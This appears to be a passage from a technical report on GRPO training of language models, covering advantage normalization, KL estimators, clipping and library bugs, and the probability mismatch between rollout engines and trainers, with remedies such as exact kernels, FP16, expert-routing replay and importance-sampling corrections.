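The size of the group limits this effect. With eight responses, the most uneven group that still provides a signal has one right answer or one wrong one. Its multiplier is 3.0, which is 1.5 times that of an evenly split group. With 64 responses, the largest difference is fourfold. The formula gives as much extra weight to questions the model has almost mastered as to hard ones, where the extra weight might be welcome.

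Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do more harm when rewards are graded. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so noise in a reward model can cause a full-sized update. TRL can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales all questions equally, or skip the division. Hugging Face cautions that without the division, the size of an update depends on the scale of the rewards. NeMo RL has an option to limit extreme advantages, which is off by default.

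By default, TRL and verl both average over all tokens, which corrects most of the length bias. They still divide by the group's standard deviation, so the bias from that step remains. In TRL, the `dr_grpo` loss changes only the averaging, and the user has to turn off the standard-deviation scaling separately. For Dr. GRPO, verl lists three settings to change, one of which turns off the KL penalty. A run labeled Dr. GRPO may therefore use only part of the method.

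The mathematical argument for Dr. GRPO is stronger than the evidence from its benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues compared their final model with other teams' models, which differed from it in more than the loss, so a higher score cannot show how much either correction contributed.

### Failed rewards and unfinished responses

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so one bad reward changes the advantages of the whole group. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that the verifiers library gives a reward of zero when a reward function crashes, while TRL marks a missing reward as "not a number" before it computes the group's advantages.

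Suppose all four responses to a question are correct, but the checking program crashes on one. If the software gives that response a reward of zero, its advantage is −1.73 and the others have 0.58, so the update discourages a correct answer. If the software instead left the failed response out of the group, the remaining three would have equal rewards and the question would produce no update.

Unfinished responses raise a similar problem. By default, TRL and NeMo RL both train on responses that hit the length limit. If the user excludes them, NeMo RL removes them from the loss but still counts their rewards in the group's baseline. For example, if two finished responses get a reward of 1 and two unfinished ones get 0, each finished response has an advantage of 1. If the baseline left out the unfinished responses, those advantages would be zero.

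### Where the KL penalty goes and how code estimates it

GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, which matters partly because GRPO also normalizes rewards. Suppose a group has four correct responses, with KL penalties of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If the software subtracts these from the reward and then normalizes within the group, the advantages range from 1.34 to −1.34. Normalization has scaled tiny differences in the penalty up to the size of ordinary advantages, which cannot happen when the penalty is in the loss.

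The exact KL divergence at one position requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Libraries usually estimate it from the sampled token alone. With $q$ as in GRPO's loss, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, the three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log q,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log q)^2,\qquad k_3=q-\log q-1$$

$k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the true KL divergence on average if the samples come from the current policy. $k_1$ can be negative for a single token, while $k_3$ never is and usually varies less. *DeepSeekMath*, TRL and NeMo RL use $k_3$.

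A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient. Consider a policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to the first token's raw output is 0.222. The estimators give these averages:

| Estimator | Value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
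|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

A positive gradient here moves the policy back toward the reference model. When the KL penalty is in the loss, $k_1$ has the right value, but on average it does not restrain the policy. $k_2$ gives exactly the right gradient, although its value is wrong. When the penalty is in the reward, $k_1$ is correct, while $k_2$ and $k_3$ push the policy further from the reference model.

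This is because changing the weights affects the average in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often the policy samples each token. Differentiating a loss on fixed samples captures only the first effect. A penalty in the reward captures only the second, because the software treats the reward as a fixed number. For $k_3$, the two parts are 0.300 and −0.078, which add up to the true gradient of 0.222.

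The $k_3$ penalty in GRPO's loss still restrains the policy. Its average gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is also smallest when the two models agree. For a sampled token, the $k_3$ gradient is about four times as large as the $k_2$ gradient when the policy gives the token one tenth of the reference probability, but less than half as large when the policy gives it ten times the reference probability. The two gradients are nearly the same when the policy has barely moved from the reference.

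A comment in verl's July 2026 code notes that $k_1$ and $k_3$ have the wrong expected gradient. The `k3+` option reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. verl also caps ordinary $k_3$ at 10, and a capped value has no gradient, so the penalty on a token stops affecting training once the reference model assigns that token about 14 times the probability that the policy does.

All this assumes on-policy samples, but the samples are no longer on-policy after the first update on a batch. NVIDIA describes a correction that multiplies the KL estimate by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the same ratio that appears in the clipped term. NeMo RL and TRL both offer it but leave it off by default. If the software also differentiates the ratio, the correction adds the missing −0.078 in the example, which also corrects the gradient of $k_3$.

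### Reusing responses

Clipping matters only after the first update on a batch. The trainer can make several updates by going over the whole batch repeatedly or by splitting it into mini-batches and updating the weights after each one. In verl, a batch of 1,024 prompts with a mini-batch size of 256 gives four updates, and clipping can affect the last three.

TRL makes one update per batch by default, so the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ has no effect. The same value copied from a paper can limit training in a library that makes several updates per batch.

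TRL supports mini-batch updates. Hugging Face documented only one update per generation in version 0.14.0, but by September 2025 its documentation for version 0.22.1 included a recipe that split each batch of responses into four mini-batches. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) states that TRL supports repeated passes but not mini-batch updates, which is true only of its default behaviour.

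Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 Qwen2.5 models to compare GRPO's clipping with a smooth penalty. Their method, CFPO, replaces the clipped term with

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

When the advantage $A$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the probability ratio $\rho$ is 1.3, clipping gives no gradient, while CFPO pulls the ratio back toward 1.2. The CFPO experiments covered 80 models. Of these, 48 were trained in TRL, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters and up to 16 passes over each batch. The other 32 had 3 billion parameters and were trained in verl, with up to eight passes and four different numbers of mini-batches.

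In TRL, GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. CFPO stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. The number of passes alone can therefore determine whether a GRPO run succeeds. The experiments do not measure the difference between the libraries, because they compared two losses within each library and did not match the runs across libraries.

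The libraries also treat large probability ratios differently. Standard clipping does not limit the ratio when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen. If that probability rises tenfold, so does the token's loss. verl caps the ratio at 3 in such cases, and tokens above the cap contribute no gradient. NeMo RL supports the same cap, and TRL has a similar option that is off by default.

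### A fault in TRL's KL correction

Some variants of GRPO use one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. The best known is GSPO, from the Qwen developers. TRL computes this ratio by averaging the logarithms of the token ratios. In 2026, this response-level option turned out to interfere with the KL correction.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a fault in TRL and attributes the fix to pull request 6594. When a user chose ratios for whole responses, TRL multiplied every token's KL estimate by the response's average ratio, when it should have used each token's own ratio. The loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published formula.

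For example, if a response has two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5, the correct code doubles the first token's KL estimate and halves the second's. The average of the ratios' logarithms is zero, so the faulty code multiplies both estimates by 1, which leaves them uncorrected.

Bajaj mistakenly defines the ratio with the reference model in the denominator. The old policy belongs there, because the correction accounts for samples from that policy, as NVIDIA's derivation shows. Bajaj also overstates the fault's reach by writing that it affected every TRL run with ratios for whole responses. It affected only those in which the user had turned on both the KL penalty and its correction, which are off by default. The GSPO recipe in Hugging Face's documentation sets the KL penalty to zero, so anyone who followed it was unaffected.

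Liger, which had used each token's own ratio, nearly adopted the same fault. The April 2026 proposal that corrected Liger's averaging also changed the ratio calculation to match TRL's. Its author described the existing code as wrong because it disagreed with TRL, and changed the reference calculation in Liger's tests to match, so the faulty formula would have passed them.

NeMo RL had a different problem with whole-response ratios. A single switch controlled two calculations, according to a code change proposed in April (NVIDIA, 2026). The code averaged the token log-ratios for the policy ratio but summed them for the mismatch correction. If 9,000 tokens each have a log-ratio of −0.0005, averaging gives a ratio of 0.9995, while summing gives 0.011. A user who turned on the switch to get GSPO's stable policy ratio could therefore shrink the gradient from long responses almost to zero. The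 proposed change gave the mismatch correction its own setting.

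## Why do the rollout engine and the trainer disagree about the same model?

The rollout engine and the trainer can hold identical weights, read the same text and still give the next token different probabilities. For token $y_t$, the gap is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{engine}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.48, $\delta_t$ is about −0.04. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces this gap across one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. In the rollout engine, the model continued "The problem states" with "that". At the same point, the trainer gave a 56 percent probability to a colon and a line break, which would have ended the clause. The two nearly agreed on most other words in the sentence.

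Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in a post first published on 5 August 2025. They trained a dense Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 32 H100 GPUs and compared vLLM's probabilities with FSDP's. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. Training that looked on-policy was therefore off-policy, because vLLM sampled the responses from a different distribution than the one the trainer was differentiating. By 22 August, slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF had all added the correction the post proposed.

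### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a floating-point number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

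Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals. Each layer of a language model computes many sums, often with thousands of terms, and passes the rounded results to the next layer, so anything that changes the order of addition can change the final probabilities.

### Kernels, batches and parallel layouts

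A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Rollout engines use kernels built for fast generation, such as those in the FlashInfer library. Trainers cannot use these kernels, so they use different ones. The two sets do the same math but divide and order the sums differently.

Even a single kernel can give different results for the same input, because the result may depend on the batch size. A kernel usually assigns whole sums to each GPU core. A small batch may have too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. In a rollout engine, the batch size changes constantly as responses finish and new ones start, so a token's probability can depend on how many other responses are in progress.

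Thinking Machines traced nondeterminism in a language model's forward pass to changes in batch size, not to the unpredictable order in which parallel GPU cores finish their work, which people often blame. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with the same inputs gave exactly the same result every time, but changing the batch size changed the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism.

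The effect is visible in the generated text. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same.

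Attention adds another difference, because the engine generates one token at a time while the trainer processes the whole response at once. Suppose a kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks of 32, so that a sequence of 128 tokens makes four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the KV cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. The sum then has five parts instead of four, which changes its rounding.

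The parallel layout matters for the same reason. If tensor parallelism splits a sum over eight GPUs for training and two for generation, the GPUs add different partial results. In the lecture *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), Yao and colleagues report that the largest gap in a response grew as the two layouts became less alike and as the response got longer, though a longer response has more chances to contain an extreme token. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) addresses another source of mismatch, the recurrent layers in some newer models. These layers update a running state token by token during generation but process long sequences in chunks during training.

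### Precision and expert routing

Most rollout engines and trainers compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. It can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If the engine and the trainer round a token's raw output in that range to neighbouring values, the token's odds differ by a factor of 1.13.

Some teams speed up generation by running the engine in 8-bit precision while the trainer stays at 16-bit, so the engine runs a slightly different model. In Yao and colleagues' tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the largest difference between the probabilities the engine and trainer gave the same token rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0 when the engine used 8-bit integers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. After 40 steps, accuracy was 46.5 percent with a 16-bit engine and 26.4 percent with an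 8-bit floating-point engine and no correction for the mismatch.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can cause a large difference in the output. A router in each layer scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can make the router pick a different expert, which has entirely different weights.

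Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this adds. They loaded identical weights into vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, both in BF16, and compared the log-probabilities of up to 256 likely tokens at each of 6,000 positions. They tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B.

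| | Dense model | Experts agree in every layer | Experts differ in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.079 | 0.240 | 0.343 |
| Differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 4.51% | 10.35% |
| Differences above 1 | 0.0001% | 0.47% | 1.62% |

The rollout engine and the trainer selected different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and their selections matched in every layer at only 8 percent of positions. At 18.5 percent of the positions where they differed in seven or more layers, their log-probabilities for the token differed by more than 0.5. A difference of 0.5 means that one program assigned the token 1.65 times the probability that the other did.

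Routing does not fully explain the disagreement, because the mixture-of-experts model had larger differences than the dense one even where both programs chose the same experts. Different routing earlier in the text may have affected these tokens through the attention data, but Yu and colleagues could not test this because only 0.25 percent of tokens followed text on which the two programs' routing had matched throughout. They also observed the routing without changing it, so they call it a major amplifier of the differences, not the sole source.

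The same study shows which tokens the mismatch affects most. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for the sampled token, $q$ the engine's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. Then

$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1.58 for one with a probability of 0.10. The typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied less than twofold between high-probability and low-probability tokens. The same numerical disagreement barely changes the weight of a high-probability token but can greatly change the weight of a low-probability one.

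The measured gaps are too small to explain a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. The largest $\varepsilon$ among about 12 million tokens sampled from the dense model was 2.13, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.89. Yao and colleagues used a larger model and a different trainer, and some of the extreme gaps in their run may have had causes other than rounding.

### Changes between sampling and training

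The engine can also return a different probability from the one it used for sampling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampling settings exclude the least likely one. The engine then draws the first token with a probability of 0.667, but it may return the original 0.6. The trainer also computes 0.6, so the two values match even though the token was sampled from a different distribution. In August 2025, version 1 of vLLM's engine could not directly return the probabilities it had sampled from. Yao and colleagues patched this and raised the precision of the output layer, which reduced the gap between the engine and the trainer but did not remove it.

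In other cases the trainer receives different tokens from the ones the model generated. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that converting tokens to text and back does not always restore the original tokens. A model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer encodes the finished word as one token. The trainer would then compute the probability of a token that the model never chose. The risk is greatest in conversations with several turns, where software often passes messages as text.

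Chat templates can change the text. Qwen3's template removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns when the user writes again. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, the engine then writes the second answer without the earlier reasoning, but a trainer that joins the original turns into one sequence includes it. The two therefore compute probabilities for the same answer after different texts. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* warns that the Qwen3 and QwQ-32B templates can make verl's turn-by-turn tokenization inaccurate.

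Masters and colleagues describe a fault from verl issue 2165 in GRPO training of Qwen3-4B. The trainer's tokenizer inserted an empty pair of thinking tags into the assistant's turns, but the rollout engine's sequences didn't contain these tags. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the mask that marks the model's own tokens by tens of positions. A shifted mask can make the loss include tokens that the model didn't write and leave out some that it did. Six users reproduced the fault. Matching kernels and precision would not have prevented it, because the trainer and the rollout engine were processing different sequences.

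### A rollout engine that matches the trainer exactly

Reward can collapse for many reasons, such as a high learning rate or a faulty reward, so a gap between the rollout engine's and trainer's probabilities in the training logs doesn't show that the gap caused the collapse. In an early test, Thinking Machines trained a Qwen2.5-VL model on mathematics with the two sets of probabilities matching exactly. The reward rose smoothly, whereas it collapsed partway through an ordinary run that didn't correct for the gap.

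A more detailed test became possible in May 2026, when verl's developers released VeXact, a rollout engine whose log-probabilities are bit-for-bit identical to FSDP's. VeXact and the trainer share one Hugging Face model definition and the same kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size. Any difference between a run with VeXact and one with vLLM should therefore come from the numerical discrepancy between vLLM and the trainer.

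The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch. It has no probability ratio and no clipping, so neither could hide or distort the effect. The larger test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 64 H100 GPUs with about 17,000 mathematics problems and responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The run with vLLM improved at first and began to decline after step 280:

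| Run | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, highest reported | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The dense Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern in a smaller test. Its reward and gradient were unstable under vLLM, while the run under VeXact was much steadier. The numerical discrepancy can therefore destabilize training even in a model without a mixture of experts.

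### Why recomputing and reusing old probabilities both fail

The probability ratio in PPO and GRPO requires the old policy's probability for each token. The trainer can compute these probabilities by evaluating the finished response again before the first update (recomputation), or the framework can use the ones that the rollout engine recorded during generation (bypass).

Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.10. The token then appears in the data twice as often as it would if the trainer's policy had generated the data. With recomputation, the ratio at the first update is 0.10/0.10, or 1, so the loss does not correct for this. With bypass, the ratio is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, which corrects for it. But Yao and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping can then act before the policy has changed. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the lower limit is 0.8, so this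 token contributes no gradient if its advantage is negative.

The VeXact experiments compared both methods by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making four updates per batch:

| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM with recomputation | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM with bypass | Fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further |

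A rise in the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies is the usual warning sign, but with recomputation the estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The estimates used the trainer's probabilities for both policies, so they could not reflect the mismatch between the trainer and the engine.

The paper then measured how the probability ratio changed each token's contribution to the loss. The average change stayed near zero with the engine's probabilities, but with the trainer's it was larger for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones. Recomputation had therefore biased the updates, and a bias accumulates over many steps instead of averaging out as random noise tends to.

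Bypass uses the right old probability, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model. The paper argues that, because of rounding effects that exist only in the trainer, an update can improve the policy by the trainer's calculations without improving its responses. To test this, the team recomputed the log-probabilities of past responses after each of the first ten updates on GSM8K. With vLLM, 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the wrong direction (for example, becoming less likely despite a positive advantage), compared with none with VeXact.

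That perfect result is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one token can hurt another even when the arithmetic matches exactly. The test also covers only ten steps, ending long before the reward fell in the main experiment. It supports the explanation for bypass but does not establish that this mechanism caused the decline.

### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

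All the VeXact experiments used mathematics problems and trained with FSDP. VeXact also did better in the GRPO comparison with two more random seeds, on a second dataset and with Llama 3.2 1B. The mixture-of-experts model was tested only with REINFORCE, so the experiments do not show how quickly it would fail under GRPO. They also did not cover Megatron, SGLang or tool-use tasks. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and Fu (2025) describe the problem as particularly acute in reasoning and agent training.

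The mismatch may do little harm on easier tasks. Yao and colleagues saw instability when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on difficult mathematics, but they thought the mismatch might be negligible for a model of the same size on GSM8K.

Researchers disagree about whether the numerical mismatch changes during training. Li and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant in runs of 40 steps, which they kept short to avoid collapse. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for thousands of steps and found that smaller updates reduced the mismatch at around step 3,000. They concluded that the mismatch depends on the course of training and not only on numerical precision. The two results could both be right if the mismatch is steady at first and grows later, as training moves the weights to values where rounding matters more.

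## How can the mismatch between rollout engine and trainer be reduced?

A team can make the rollout engine and the trainer agree more closely, or it can accept the gap and correct the gradient for it. Either way, it helps to first remove the causes unrelated to arithmetic. Li and colleagues passed token IDs instead of text from the engine to the trainer. They also sampled at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, so the engine reported exactly the probabilities it had sampled from. The only remaining causes of mismatch were differences in arithmetic and outdated weights.

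### Adding numbers in the same order

VeXact, the exact rollout engine, uses batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition fixed. In attention, these kernels never split one token's sum among GPU cores, so a small batch can leave some cores idle. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average slowdown at a factor of two and estimates that generation takes about 70 percent of RL training time. At those rates, each training step would take about 1.7 times as long.

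Batch invariance is not enough if training and generation split matrices over different numbers of GPUs. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, tree-based kernels solve this problem by also fixing the order of addition across GPUs. DeepSeek-V4 uses two attention kernels to recover some of the lost speed.

### Raising the precision

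FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats. BF16 has eight bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16's rounding errors are one eighth as large. A rollout engine and a trainer that add numbers in different orders are therefore more likely to round to the same result in FP16.

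Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent in verl and 84 percent in OAT before collapsing. With FP16 in both the trainer and the engine, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached about 99 percent at the same speed. Keeping BF16 in the trainer and running the engine in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower.

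FP16's weakness is its narrow range. It cannot represent numbers above about 65,500, and a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero. Trainers therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by it afterwards. With a factor of 65,536, the 10⁻⁸ gradient becomes about 0.00066, which FP16 can represent.

This does not work for every model. Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients when they stored the trainer's weights in FP16, even though the scaling factor adjusted automatically. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a 456-billion-parameter model, describes gradients from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, a range too wide for any single scaling factor to fit into FP16.

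MiniMax instead raised the precision of one layer. It compared the engine and the trainer layer by layer and traced most of the error to unusually large values in the output layer. Computing that layer in 32 bits made the two sets of probabilities closely match again, while the other layers stayed in 16 bits to keep their speed. However, this removes only the rounding in the output layer, so differences from earlier layers remain. Qi and colleagues note that it did not prevent training from collapsing in other projects.

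### Replaying the engine's choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, higher precision makes it less likely that the engine and the trainer choose different experts, but does not rule it out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, make the trainer use the engine's choices. The engine records which experts processed each token in each layer, and the trainer computes their weights as

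$$g_i=\frac{m_i\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j m_j\exp(s_j)}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the engine chose expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the trainer's own score for that expert. Suppose the model uses two of three experts. The engine scores them 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, and the trainer scores them 2.000, 1.000 and 1.001. Without replay, the trainer would use the first and third experts. With replay it uses the first and second, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because the weights come from the trainer's scores, the router still receives a gradient.

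Ma and colleagues compared SGLang with Megatron on about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Replaying the engine's expert choices in the trainer halved the KL divergence between the two, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for a dense 8-billion-parameter model. It also made large differences one-tenth as common and slowed training by 3.45 percent. In conversations with several turns, the engine can store the recorded choices alongside the KV cache, so it does not have to process earlier turns again.

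Replay can also help with outdated weights. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions. One replays the trainer's expert choices under the old weights, which keeps the experts fixed over several updates but does not reduce the mismatch with the engine. The other replays the engine's choices and addresses both problems. But the recorded choices become outdated as training continues on the same batch, and *PR2* (2026) identifies this as a key reason replay can degrade training.

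### Training in the engine's low precision

A team that runs its rollout engine in 4-bit precision for speed can make the trainer's forward pass match it. In QaRL, the trainer keeps 16-bit weights but quantizes them on every forward pass and multiplies matrices in the same low-bit format as the engine. The backward pass runs in full precision. The rounding in quantization has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the trainer computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened.

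Gu and colleagues compared QaRL with ordinary 16-bit training and with a 4-bit engine paired with a 16-bit trainer. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | 16-bit throughout | 4-bit engine only | QaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

QaRL trained the larger model 1.3 times as fast as 16-bit training, compared with 1.4 times for the 4-bit engine alone. The QaRL runs also used a different loss, which limits the influence of responses that contain garbled text, so some of the improvement may come from the loss rather than the matching precision.

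### Reweighting tokens and responses

The other remedies leave the engine and the trainer unchanged. Let $p_t$ be the trainer's probability for a token at the weights that generated it, $q_t$ the engine's probability at the same weights, and $k_t=p_t/q_t$. Multiplying the token's clipped GRPO term by $k_t$ corrects for the engine sampling it with probability $q_t$ instead of $p_t$. Clipping still works as intended, because the policy ratio $\rho_t$ inside the term stays at 1 until the first update.

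A few very large ratios can dominate the gradient, so most methods limit them. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight at a constant $C$. Masked importance sampling drops a token whose ratio falls outside a range, which for the method IcePop is 0.5 to 5:

$$w_t^{\mathrm{trunc}}=\min(k_t,C),\qquad w_t^{\mathrm{mask}}=\begin{cases}k_t & \text{if } \alpha\le k_t\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

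The sequence-level versions apply a cap or a limit to the product $K=\prod_t k_t$ and give every token in the response the same weight. For a response of three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1.1 and 6, $K$ is 3.3 and the weights are:

| Method | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact token ratio | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 |
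| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Sequence truncation at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence masking above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation keeps the third token but caps its weight, while masking discards it as unreliable. At the sequence level, this one token doubles the weight of the whole response under truncation and removes the response under masking. Token-level weights correct for the mismatch in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for the mismatch in the probability of that earlier text. The product of all the token weights corrects for both, but it becomes very noisy in long responses.

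In Qi and colleagues' BF16 test, token truncation delayed the collapse, and scores peaked at 82 percent in verl and 88 percent in OAT. Sequence masking was the only correction that kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and peaked at 95 percent. It scored 34 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 39 percent for the model trained in FP16.

Importance weights require the trainer to compute each response's token probabilities under the old parameters, which takes an extra forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this extra pass takes up a quarter of the new training time. Frameworks that already recompute the old probabilities for PPO's ratio don't need an additional pass.

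A fixed cap falls mainly on unlikely tokens, whose ratios react most to numerical disagreement. Yu and colleagues therefore propose calibrated importance sampling, with a cap that depends on the trainer's probability:

$$w_t=\min\left(k_t,\ 1+\lambda(1-p_t)\right)$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.23 for one with a probability of 0.9. The code sets a minimum of 0.005 for $1-p_t$, because otherwise rounding in the stored probabilities would affect the cap for near-certain tokens.

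They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three random seeds each. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token truncation | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
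| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Sequence masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Calibrated sampling scored highest on all three models, but it beat the next-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the same as the variation between seeds. FP16 barely helped, unlike in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The uncorrected runs on GSM8K still improved on the starting models, so this comparison measures small gains in accuracy, whereas Qi and colleagues tested which methods remain stable over a long run.

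Limiting the wrong weights can be worse than no correction. When Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights on the first model to at least about one half, its average fell to 6.0 percent, far below its starting level. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated cap but gave an average of only 8.9 percent.

### Score centering

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) removes the bias by subtraction. If every response gets a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the average gradient is zero when the engine and the trainer agree. But suppose the engine gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the trainer gives each 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the first token's raw output is 0.5 when the engine samples that token and −0.5 when it samples the other. The average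 is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training makes the first token more likely even though both tokens earn the same reward.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. It pulls the trainer's probabilities toward the engine's, which would be harmless if the engine stayed fixed, but the engine then receives the new weights and adds its error again. For example, if the trainer's probability reaches 0.6 and the engine distorts the odds as before, the engine's probability rises to 0.69, and the trainer's then moves toward that value.

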